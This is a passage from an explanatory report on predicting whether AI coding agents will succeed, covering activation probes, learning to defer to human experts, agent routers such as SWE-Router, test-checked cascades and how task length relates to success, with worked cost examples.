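The researchers compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with a predictor that saw only an embedding of the question from a separate model. They trained the probe and the text predictor on trivia, then tested them on other subjects too. These are the average AUCs for six open-weight models:

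| Test questions | Probe | Text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same kind as in training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text predictor was slightly better on familiar questions, but the probe was better on most new subjects. No method did much better than chance on the word problems, which take several steps of reasoning and so resemble an agent's work more than the other questions do. The probe worked reasonably well with 160 training questions, and as well with 2,560 as with the full set of over 48,000.

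Training a probe on several subjects at once helps. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, trained a probe for a small Llama model on general instructions, mathematics and factual knowledge together. On new questions from the same sources, its average AUC was 0.69, against 0.59 for text embeddings and 0.50 for asking the model. In a brief test on questions that require several searches, using the probe to decide when the model needed tools gave better accuracy than the alternatives at the same cost.

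The more a model reasons before answering, the less accurately its activations before that reasoning seem to predict success. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS-20B answered mathematics questions at three levels of reasoning effort. From the lowest level to the highest, its success rate rose from 87% to 92%, while the AUC of a simple probe on those activations fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The probe remained slightly better than a predictor based on the words in the question, whose AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.58. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at the highest level, which suggests that the activations still contained some information that the simple probe could not use. An agent does far more work after the prompt than a model answering a mathematics question, so probes may lose even more of their accuracy on agent tasks.

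Some of what a probe detects may also be evident from the question's wording. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would agree, which is related to correctness but not the same. On factual questions, probes on the early layers were usefully accurate, but a simple count of the words in the question did at least as well in 9 of 11 cases. Probes on the best layer in each case outperformed the word counts, with an average AUC of 0.88 compared with 0.81.

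A successful probe may not show that a model has private information about its own abilities, because much of the useful information seems to be about the question, and a different, strong model can extract it. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) predicted the success of 11 leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, from the activations of other, open-weight models. The average AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the best predictor that used text embeddings. For the open-weight models in the study, another model's activations could predict success better than their own did.

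That helps anyone who uses a commercial agent and cannot see its activations. It also exceeds the limit that text-based routers seemed to have reached. In the same pool of leading models, a router using activations closed 46% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle, compared with 35% for the best text-based router. But part of the high AUC probably comes from recognising which benchmark a question belongs to. When Varshney and colleagues left one benchmark's questions out of training, in a different pool of models, the AUC on those questions was only 0.64, though text-based predictors reached at most 0.55.

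Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with a single answer. Ge and colleagues ran the closest test for coding agents, using the activations of a separate open-weight model as embeddings. From the problem statement alone, those activations predicted success on SWE-bench Verified slightly less well than a strong model's ratings did. For a bug like the engineer's, asking a strong model specific questions about the task may therefore work at least as well as reading another model's activations.

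## The view that some tasks should go to a person

When either an agent or a colleague could fix a bug, deciding who should get it requires estimating the colleague's chance of success as well as the agent's. One line of research therefore treats a person as another option for the router, with a success rate and a price like any model's.

### When a program should decline

The idea began with programs that could refuse a case. In papers of 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow asked when a recognition program, such as one that reads characters, should decline to answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and declining costs c. If the program's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the program should answer only when

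p > 1 − c

This is Chow's rule. With c at 0.2, the program answers when its chance of error is below 20%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the general form, in which the program answers if its chance of error is below (d − r) / (w − r), where d, r and w are the losses from declining, being right and being wrong. The engineer's delegation threshold follows the same rule, with her own values for d, r and w.

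Chow also found that declining has diminishing returns, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains. A program that declines its least certain cases first avoids, on average, half an error for each case it declines at 50% confidence, but only a tenth of an error for each case it later declines at 90%.

The weak point is that c is the same for every case, which would be right if whoever handled the declined cases did equally well on all of them.

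### Forecasting the person too

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a program that looks for melanoma and passes difficult cases to a doctor. The program is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, so under Chow's rule it would pass them on. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the program should answer despite its uncertainty. Where the doctor is especially good, the program should pass on more cases than it would based on its own confidence alone.

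Madras and colleagues called this learning to defer. The program tries to minimise the loss of the whole system,

Σ [(1 − s) × program's loss + s × person's loss]

where s is 1 for a case that the program passes on and 0 otherwise. Chow's rule puts a constant in place of the person's loss. Madras and colleagues proved that the two approaches coincide if the person does equally well on every case.

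People who repair software don't always succeed, as the many failed human attempts at Kwa and colleagues' longest tasks show. A forecaster who assumes that a person would succeed will send too many of the hardest tasks to people.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train one program to do both jobs. An ordinary classifier has one output for each possible label, and the outputs add up to 1. Theirs has an extra output, "defer". Each training case comes with the correct label and the person's own answer, and the loss on that case is

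−log q(correct label) − [1 if the person was right, 0 if not] × log q(defer)

where q is the size of an output. If the person was wrong, only the first term counts, and training raises the output for the correct label. If the person was right, the second term also rewards a larger "defer" output, which has to compete with the correct label for a share of the total.

Let r be the person's chance of being right on cases of a given kind. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the output for a label with probability η of being right is η/(1 + r), and the output for "defer" is r/(1 + r). The largest output therefore belongs to whichever is more likely to be right, the program's best label or the person. For example, if the program's best label has a 70% chance of being right and the person is right on 90% of such cases, the outputs are 0.7/1.9 = 0.37 and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47, so the program defers.

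A simpler method trains a classifier and a separate predictor of the person's success, then compares them. Mozannar and Sontag found that training them separately can waste the classifier's limited capacity on cases that the person will handle anyway. They tested both methods on images from ten classes, with a simulated expert who recognised five classes perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate training. In a test on offensive tweets, the gap was only half a percentage point.

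An engineer who rents a commercial agent can't retrain it to concentrate on the bugs her colleagues handle badly, so she loses most of the benefit of joint training. She can still compare the agent's predicted chance of fixing a bug with a colleague's, but she needs past results for both, and raw success rates may mislead her. If the team has always given its hardest bugs to its best developer, that developer's record will look worse than it should.

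### Agent or person

Suppose the agent has a 70% chance of fixing a bug at a cost of $5, and a colleague has a 90% chance at a cost of $100. If a failure does no further harm, these are the expected values:

| Value of success | Agent | Person | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $275 | $260 | Agent |
| $475 | $327.50 | $327.50 | Either |
| $1,000 | $695 | $800 | Person |

Choosing the person raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points and the cost by $95, so it is worthwhile when success is worth more than $475 (95/0.2). If a failure does the same harm whoever causes it, the engineer should add that harm to the value of success and compare the total with $475.

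The forecast for the person matters as much as the forecast for the agent. The agent is the better choice if the colleague's chance of fixing the $1,000 bug is below 79.5%. If that chance is really 75%, for example, the expected value of giving the bug to the colleague falls to $650.

The engineer's third option is to work on the bug with the agent. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) observed developers using a coding agent on real issues. When they gave the agent the whole issue description at once, they resolved 38% of the issues. They used an average of 10.3 prompts on the issues they resolved and 7.1 on the others. The extra prompts may have helped, or developers may have given up sooner on issues that were going badly. Either way, working with an agent has a different chance of success and a different cost from leaving the task to the person or the agent alone, so it needs a separate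 forecast.

### When the person's time is short

The colleague can't take every bug worth more than $475. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) works out the best assignment when each person or model can handle only a fixed share of the tasks. With one person and one AI system, the person should get the tasks where their advantage over the AI is largest.

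In an invented example, the colleague has time for one of four equally valuable bugs:

| Bug | Agent's chance | Person's chance | Gain from using the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| B | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| C | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| D | 10% | 15% | 5 points |

If the team assigned bugs using only the agent's forecasts, it would give the colleague bug D and could expect to fix 1.80 of the four bugs. Giving the colleague bug B instead raises that to 2.15.

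The general rule subtracts an amount λ from each option's chance of success and picks the option with the highest result. λ represents the value of the person's time on other tasks, and economists call it a shadow price because nobody pays it. In the example, the colleague gets only bug B if their λ is between 20 and 40 points and the agent's is zero. Similarly, using the person for the $1,000 bug above gains $105, so the agent should get that bug if the colleague could gain more than $105 by spending the same hours on something else.

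Nobody knows the right penalty in advance, so Wu, Kher and Smyth adjust it as tasks arrive. Each option has a counter. If the target is to give the person 10% of the tasks, the person's counter rises by 0.9 with each task the person gets and falls by 0.1, but never below zero, with each task that goes elsewhere. The program scores each option by subtracting a multiple of its counter from its estimated chance of success. With a multiple of 0.1, giving the person one task lowers the person's next score by 9 percentage points, and giving the agent nine tasks removes the penalty. In tests on tables, images and text, this method did better than random assignment in the same proportions, which is a weak baseline.

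Learning to make these forecasts can also take up the person's time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model whose answers go either straight to the user or to a human expert with a queue. Only the expert's reviews reveal whether the model was right, so each review that improves the forecast lengthens the queue. Similarly, an engineer who reviews only the patches she doubts won't find out how often the patches she trusts are wrong.

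Almost all tests of learning to defer use single decisions, such as labelling an image or a chest X-ray, and many use simulated experts. Few tests send an agent's longer tasks to real people, so the case for doing so depends more on arithmetic than on measured results.

### How well people predict an AI's success

In most teams, a person judges which tasks to give to an AI agent, often starting from a few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 pairs of estimates across 79 kinds of task.

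People generalised in ways that seem sensible but were sometimes wrong. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked players' positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identical problem. Vafa and colleagues point out that a stronger model can therefore do worse in practice than a weaker one. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who trusts the second model with all of mathematics will get more wrong answers than a user who trusts the first only with arithmetic.

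They then scored eight models by how well people's beliefs matched the models' answers. GPT-4 had the highest score for a user who delegates at 50% confidence and the lowest for one who requires 99%. This is weaker evidence against strong models than it sounds, because the beliefs came from a small language model trained to imitate the participants, and the eight scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. At that threshold the score depends almost entirely on wrong answers, so these scores imply that the average belief in a wrong answer was a little over 60%, and only a point or two higher for GPT-4 than for Alpaca, a much smaller model.

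Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models released from 2020 to 2023 on five kinds of question, including addition, anagrams and science. The models succeeded less often as questions became harder for people, but no level of difficulty was low enough to guarantee success. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. The specific errors belong to older models, but they show why success on a hard task is poor evidence of success on every easier one.

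*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested whether people expect problems that are hard for humans to be hard for an AI too. The researchers paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results on school mathematics problems and 222 people to predict a randomly chosen person's. When the share of people who got a problem wrong was 10 percentage points higher, the predicted chance of success was 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success on these problems was unrelated to their difficulty for people. In effect, the participants predicted ChatGPT's results using an item response model with each problem's difficulty for people instead of its difficulty for ChatGPT.

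This result is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' because human difficulty, like task length, predicts success best when it varies widely. Zhou and colleagues tested addition with numbers of one to a hundred digits, whereas the school problems all came from one set of tests.

Feedback didn't fully correct the mistake. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants assigned 60 problems to either a person or an AI and learned the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which would solve 72% overall. At the end, 34% of the participants chose the AI for both kinds. When the experimenters removed the AI's name and other humanlike features, only 15% chose the AI for both, and the share who chose the best policy rose from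 55% to 73%.

People's beliefs about an AI's accuracy also carry over between different kinds of work. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, and fixed its accuracy on each task. Ending one task with an estimate 10 points higher led people to start the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people changed their estimates by about half as much as the evidence justified. If an agent's results should lower the engineer's forecast from 80% to 60%, she might lower it only to about 70%.

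### Forecasts of time saved

These experiments mostly concern short questions. Few studies have people forecast whether an agent will complete a specific longer task and then score the forecasts against the results. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asks people how much they would trust an agent with each of many tasks, which can't be scored as a forecast. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) comes closer, because participants see the robot's own estimate and its record on a similar task before each attempt, then rate their confidence that it will succeed.

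The best-known evidence from real software work concerns how long tasks take, rather than whether an AI agent will succeed at them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks from projects the developers knew well. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use it. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed AI had saved them 20%.

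The trial measured forecasts of time saved rather than success. The developers worked on each task until they were satisfied with it, so they had no reason to state a chance of failure. Forecast and actual times had a correlation of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, so the developers had some idea which tasks would take longer, even though they were wrong about the average effect of AI.

*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) found a similar error on much shorter tasks. People expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task, but it saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and made no measurable difference on easy ones.

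The slowdown finding is out of date for current agents. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the data lack many of the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

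The follow-up data weakly suggest that developers can tell where AI will help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across all tasks. If that difference is real, an engineer's judgment of which bugs suit an agent is worth recording alongside the results, even if she greatly overestimates the benefit.

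## The view that the agent should start before anyone decides

Apart from the estimates that agents made during a run, every forecast described so far was made before the agent had started work, which may be too early. Two bug reports can read almost alike even though one bug needs a typo corrected and the other needs several modules rewritten, so a router given only the reports will treat them the same. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting a cheap agent start on the bug and deciding after a few steps which agent should finish it.

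Suppose half of the bugs behind similar reports are typos and half need a rewrite, and the cheap agent fixes 90% of the typos and 10% of the others. The best forecast from the report is 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who knew each bug's type would forecast 90% or 10% and score 0.09. Training on more reports cannot close that gap, because the reports don't show which type each bug is.

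Agents usually spend their first steps finding the relevant files and reproducing the fault, which may show what kind of bug it is. Having a forecaster read the code without starting work barely improved the forecasts in tests by Ge and colleagues, so an agent's first steps could improve them more.

### Why looking first cannot hurt the best decision

Suppose the strong agent fixes 95% of the typos and 70% of the rewrites. With the engineer's usual stakes, a $2 run for the cheap agent, a $12 run for the strong one and $18 for checking, delegating has these expected values:

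| Bug and agent | Typo | Rewrite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tool, cheap agent | $67 | −$37 | $15 |
| Internal tool, strong agent | $63.50 | $31 | $47.25 |
| Login system, cheap agent | $30 | −$370 | −$170 |
| Login system, strong agent | $45 | −$80 | −$17.50 |

With only the report, the engineer should give the internal tool's bug to the strong agent, for an average of $47.25. If the first steps revealed the kind of bug, she would give typos to the cheap agent and rewrites to the strong one, for an average of $49. In the login system, she should keep the bug herself if she has only the report, which is worth $0. If the first steps revealed the kind of bug, she would give typos to the strong agent and keep the rewrites, for an average of $22.50. In this example, seeing the first steps adds $1.75 when she is choosing between agents and $22.50 when she is deciding whether to delegate.

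Looking can never lower the value of the best possible decision, and the proof is short:

1. Take all the bugs with the same report, and let the first steps sort them into groups.
2. One option is best on the report alone. Its average value is the weighted average of its values in the groups.
3. Within each group, the best option is worth at least as much as that one, because the engineer could still choose it.
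4. Choosing the best option in every group is therefore worth at least as much on average. This holds for every report, so it holds for all bugs together.

Son and colleagues prove the result for two agents from the identity max(a, b) = ½(a + b + |a − b|), which also gives the size of the gain. If D is the cheap agent's value minus the strong agent's, looking adds

½ × (average of |D| − |average of D|)

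For the internal tool, D is $3.50 on typos and −$68 on rewrites, so the gain is ½ × ($35.75 − $32.25) = $1.75. The gain is zero if the same agent is better in every group, however much the steps reveal. This is true of the login system if the engineer must use one of the two agents. According to the paper's proof, there is a gain whenever the steps change the expected difference between the agents, but the change must be large enough to reverse the choice of agent.

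A real router can still do worse by watching the agent's first steps before deciding. The theorem leaves out the cost of those steps, and spending $2 to gain $1.75 would be a loss. It also assumes that the decision-maker knows the true probabilities given what the steps show. A predictor trained on a limited number of runs has to estimate them, and with more text to read, it has more chances to learn patterns that don't carry over to new runs.

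### How SWE-Router decides

In the main version of SWE-Router, the cheap agent takes three steps, each consisting of a thought, a command and the command's output. A language model with seven billion parameters then reads the bug report and the steps, and a small output layer on that model, called a value head, estimates the probability that the cheap agent will succeed. If the estimate is above a threshold, the cheap agent continues. Otherwise a stronger agent restarts from the bug report without seeing the earlier steps, because a strong model that reads a weak model's reasoning may repeat its mistakes.

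In full, the rule continues with the cheap agent if

r₁ − λ(c₁ − Kc) ≥ r₂ − λc₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the two agents' estimated chances of success, c₁ and c₂ are the costs of their runs, and λ converts money into probability. K is the number of steps taken and c the cost of each, so Kc is already spent. Son and colleagues simplify this by treating the strong agent's chance as the same for every task, which leaves a single threshold on r₁ to tune.

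They trained the value head on about 1,700 runs on artificial bugs from the SWE-Smith collection, plus runs on 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and tested it on the other 100. The strong model was Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 70.4% of all 500 tasks at 78 cents each. The cheap models were DeepSeek-V3.2, which solved 62.4% at under 5 cents, and GPT-5 mini, which solved 55.6% at about 3 cents.

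To score a router, they plot the share of tasks solved against cost as the threshold varies. Both scales run from 0 for always using the cheap model to 1 for always using the strong one, and the routing score is the area under the curve. The paper gives random assignment a score of 0, but random assignment would trace a straight line with an area of 0.5 under it.

| Steps read | DeepSeek: AUC | DeepSeek: routing score | GPT-5 mini: AUC | GPT-5 mini: routing score |
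|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (text only) | 0.620 | 0.627 | 0.613 | 0.549 |
| 1 | 0.597 | 0.768 | 0.597 | 0.702 |
| 2 | 0.605 | 0.780 | 0.594 | 0.703 |
| 3 | 0.603 | 0.750 | 0.586 | 0.694 |
| 4 | 0.596 | 0.718 | 0.617 | 0.709 |

The best result, 0.780, comes from reading two of DeepSeek's steps and is 15.3 points above the version given only the text. The AUC fell slightly, from 0.620 to 0.605. With both cheap models, reading the first step made the forecasts slightly worse at ranking tasks but greatly improved routing.

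A formula from Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, shows how this can happen. Suppose a score decides which tasks move up to the strong model. Compared with moving the same number at random, and averaged over all possible numbers, the score raises the success rate by

a(1 − a)(AUC₁ − ½) − b(1 − b)(AUC₂ − ½)

where a and b are the success rates of the cheap and strong models, and AUC₁ and AUC₂ are the score's AUCs for predicting their successes. With success rates of 62% and 70%, a score with an AUC of 0.62 for both models gains only 0.3 percentage points. It mostly finds tasks that are hard for everyone, and moving those up achieves little. A score with an AUC of 0.60 for the cheap model and 0.50 for the strong one gains 2.4 points. The cheap model's first steps may reveal trouble that the strong model wouldn't have, but Son and colleagues don't report the second AUC, so this remains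 a guess.

The improvement is also fragile. If the 100 test tasks resemble the full set, DeepSeek and Gemini differ by about eight tasks, so a single task can move the curve by an eighth of its height. On SWE-Smith tasks from repositories that the value head had not seen, reading GPT-5 mini's steps lowered the routing score from 0.626 to between 0.482 and 0.547, while reading DeepSeek's hardly changed it. Son and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between repositories, so the same could happen on a private project.

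As with other routers, the saving is small compared with what the engineer has at stake. Using Gemini instead of DeepSeek costs her 74 cents more per bug but raises the chance of success by 8 percentage points, which is worth $10.40 even for the internal tool.

### Learning about the task or about the run

A bad start could mean that the bug is hard or that this attempt has gone wrong. A router that hands the bug to another agent can use either kind of information. If the engineer has only one agent and is deciding whether to stop it and try again, she needs to know whether this attempt has gone wrong.

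*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) separated task difficulty from run-level failure by studying agents that had attempted the same tasks several times. One of the predictors it tested came from *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which had used it to end benchmark runs early. There, after training on other agents' runs on the same benchmark, the predictor saved 13 to 26% of the steps and predicted outcomes with 89 to 97% accuracy. In the repeated-attempt study, on 67,074 runs by a single coding agent and with test tasks kept out of training, its AUC was up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything and rose only to 0.77 by the end of the run. When comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, it scored between 0.45 and 0.52 through the first five steps, which is no better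 than guessing.

A simpler predictor, applied to runs by three Llama models, did pick up some information about the task. Its AUC was 0.64 after two steps and 0.75 after twenty, compared with 0.60 for a forecast based on the issue text and repository name. Some of that rise may come from recognising which of the three models produced the run.

A better estimate of the task's difficulty beforehand would help more than reading the first steps. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found that predictors reading 20 steps of a run on SWE-bench Verified had an AUC of about 0.62, while the share of other models that had failed the same issue had an AUC of 0.92. Adding the predictor's score to a forecast that already included that share and the model's identity made no measurable difference. The engineer has no such record for a new bug, so she could still learn something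 from the first steps.

Stopping bad runs early requires a much more accurate predictor. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget, stopping early raised the number of tasks solved only if the predictor's AUC within a task was at least 0.84 to 0.93. The early predictors they tested had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.55.

Waiting longer before judging a run helps. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that ignores the first 20 steps because they are too noisy. When set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it caught 30.5% of a Qwen agent's failures and saved 20.4% of its tokens. With a version that stopped more runs, restarting the agent from scratch raised its success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%. Letting the restarted agent inspect the old run's edits and reject them if it chose raised the rate to 71.8%,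 but used 43.8% more tokens. SWE-Router discards the cheap model's edits, so it may be losing useful work along with the mistakes.

### Letting the cheap agent finish

A cascade lets the cheaper agent finish and then checks its work, so nobody has to judge the run from its early steps. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026), a study from AMD and Nanyang Technological University, compared a cascade with a router. The small model was GLM-4.7-Flash, with 30 billion parameters, and the large one was GLM-4.7, with 355 billion. Both had attempted 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks once, and the researchers used the recorded runs to work out what each policy would have done.

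The cascade starts every task on the small model. If that model runs out of time, submits nothing usable or fails the tests, the large model starts the task from scratch. The router uses human estimates of how long each task would take an engineer. It sends tasks of over an hour straight to the large model and runs the cascade on the rest.

| Policy | Tasks solved | GPU-hours | Saving | Average time per task |
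|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model only | 71.2% | 2,585 | – | 41.6 minutes |
| Cascade, two-hour limit | 73.4% | 2,160 | 16.4% | 84.5 minutes |
| Router with difficulty labels | 73.4% | 2,122 | 17.9% | not reported |

The cascade takes twice as long but costs less because the small model needs far fewer GPUs than the large model, which appears to use eight, based on the figures. Zhou and colleagues recommend the cascade for background work. They conclude that a simple time limit achieves most of the savings a router could, without anyone having to predict difficulty.

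The results don't support a claim that strong. The best time limit was two hours, which was also the limit on every run in the study, so the cascade saved most when it never cut the small model off early. If running time were a good sign of difficulty, a shorter limit should have saved more. The savings came mostly from the tests, which identified the failures.

The router was also a weak comparison for the cascade. The study calls it "oracle-style", but it used only the human difficulty labels and had no information about which tasks the small model would solve. Like the cascade, it started 428 of the 466 tasks on the small model. The policies differed only on the other 38, where skipping the small model saved 38 GPU-hours, or about one per task. The small model failed about 256 of the 466 tasks, or 55%. If each failed attempt used one GPU-hour, a router that predicted every failure would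 need about 1,900 GPU-hours, a saving of 26% instead of 17.9%. It could save far more by skipping the 27% of tasks that neither model solved. Good forecasts would therefore be much more useful than the study suggests, though no existing router comes close to predicting every failure.

The extra 2.2 points of success came from tasks that the small model solved and the large one failed. Each model ran each task only once, so some of these differences could be luck. Shi and Assunção saw a larger gain, 6.91 points over the best single model, when they sent every failure to one fixed second model. They credit the gain to the second attempt, because models were not matched to tasks. Their result also assumes perfect detection of failures.

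### Who checks the result

If tests are free and perfect, a cascade hardly needs a forecast. Trying the cheap agent first costs c₁ + (1 − p)c₂ on average, where p is its chance of success, and going straight to the strong agent costs c₂. Trying the cheap agent first therefore costs less whenever p is above c₁/c₂. For the $2 and $12 agents, this is true of any bug that the $2 agent has more than a 17% chance of fixing.

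But a real bug rarely comes with the tests that will be used to judge the fix. If the engineer has to check each patch herself, at $18 a time, an attempt costs $20 with the cheap agent and $30 with the strong one, so starting with the cheap agent saves money only if p, its chance of success, is above 67%. For the hard bug, which the cheap agent has a 40% chance of fixing, her reviews raise the cascade's average cost from $9.20 to $38, while going straight to the strong agent costs $30. So she again needs a fairly good forecast of whether the cheap agent will succeed.

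Agents can write the tests instead. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on 82,579 patches for 619 tasks, which they chose partly because tests for them were hard to write. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.57% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. If the AMD and NTU cascade had used tests with those error rates, and the errors were unrelated to which tasks the large model could solve, it would have sent about 71% of the tasks to the large model instead of 55%. It would have solved about 69% of all tasks, slightly fewer than the large model alone.

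Using a model as the judge leads to a similar trade-off. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) found in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* that a cheap judge accepted 42% of a small model's wrong answers to mathematics questions. A strong judge accepted only about 5%, but it sent 46% of the questions to the expensive model when only 39% of the answers were wrong. The problem grows as cheap models improve, because their mistakes become harder to spot. One fixed judge accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) also reports that three model judges, tested on the same coding issues, accepted wrong patches more often when the patches came from stronger agents.

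The easiest check is to look for visible signs of failure, such as a logged error or a missing answer. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), a cascade with this rule caught only 11% of a small Qwen model's failures. The cascade's stronger model repaired 22 to 23% of the failures the rule caught, compared with 32 to 45% of those the rule missed, because the visible failures tended to be on the hardest questions.

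Even a benchmark's own tests miss some mistakes. *SWE-ABS* (2026) applied stricter tests to 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified and rejected 19.78% of them.

### Tasks that nobody can try first

This view assumes that a failed attempt does no harm beyond what it costs to run. That holds when an agent is fixing a bug in a copy of the code, because the engineer can delete a bad patch, but not when it pays refunds, emails customers or changes a live database.

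Suppose each failed attempt does $400 of harm, and the cheap agent succeeds 90% of the time and the strong agent 95%. Starting with the cheap agent costs an average of at least $2 + 0.1 × ($400 + $12) = $43.20, even if the strong agent never fails. Starting with the strong agent costs an average of $12 + 0.05 × $400 = $32. An attempt can also take too much time or equipment to use as a test, for instance if it occupies a laboratory for a week.

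*When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) analyzes how to choose a language model for tasks with irreversible actions, under a limit on the chance of failure. In its example of an agent that uses tools, the limit rules out every model once a task has more than about nine steps. The paper recommends changing such tasks, for example by having a person confirm before any irreversible step. The agent can write a database change and try it on a copy, so the person approving the change to the live database can see the test result as well as a forecast.

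## Does task length predict success outside software benchmarks?

Someone who wants an agent to write a training plan or reconcile receipts probably has no past results to learn from, but can still guess how long the work would take a person. The evidence that such a guess predicts success comes mostly from METR's software tasks. The largest study of other kinds of work found little relationship between task length and success.

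### Two slopes on one scale

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected 60,845 ratings of answers by 41 language models. The 6,648 tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. Raters had worked in the occupation for at least six months, and each scored five models' answers to a task from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, and 60% of the answers reached it. The fitted curve is logistic, like METR's:

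log(p/(1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ t

Here t is the human working time in minutes. Making a task ten times as long lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27, which reduces a 60% chance of success to 53%.

METR's results need converting to the same scale. If an agent's 50% horizon is four times its 80% horizon, a fourfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by log 4, or 1.39. At that rate, a tenfold increase lowers them by 2.3, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to 13%. The average slope on METR's own tasks is slightly gentler, at roughly 0.6 per doubling, or 2.0 per tenfold increase, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

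| Tasks and fit | Fall in log-odds per tenfold increase | A 60% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Software, one agent, horizons four to one | 2.3 | 13% |
| Software, average agent | 2.0 | 17% |
| Software, as refitted for comparison with O*NET | 1.08 | 34% |
| O*NET, steepest job family (personal care) | 0.39 | 50% |
| O*NET, all tasks | 0.27 | 53% |
| O*NET, healthcare practitioners | 0.06 | 59% |

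The third row is Mertens and colleagues' own fit to METR's data. It may be flatter because it combines agents of very different ability. Suppose half of the runs come from an agent with a 6-minute horizon and half from one with a 10-hour horizon, and each agent's log-odds of success fall by 2.3 when tasks get ten times longer. Their combined success rate is 75% on 6-minute tasks and 50% on 1-hour tasks, a fall of only 1.07 in log-odds.

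The choice of slope can determine whether a task is worth delegating. If an agent succeeds at 60% of 1-hour tasks, a slope of 0.27 predicts a 53% chance of success on a 10-hour task, while METR's slope predicts 13%. If delegation is worthwhile only above 38%, the 10-hour task is worth delegating under the first slope but not the second. Length is also a poor way to rank tasks by their chance of success when the slope is as flat as 0.27. The middle 80% of the O*NET tasks take from half an hour to 25 hours, and over that range a slope of 0.27 gives an AUC of about 0.55 for a single model, compared with about 0.8 for METR's slope.

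A time horizon is not very informative when the curve is this flat. The equation gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of under three seconds. A small improvement in success rates across all task lengths also makes the horizon much longer. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task that leading models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, while their success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

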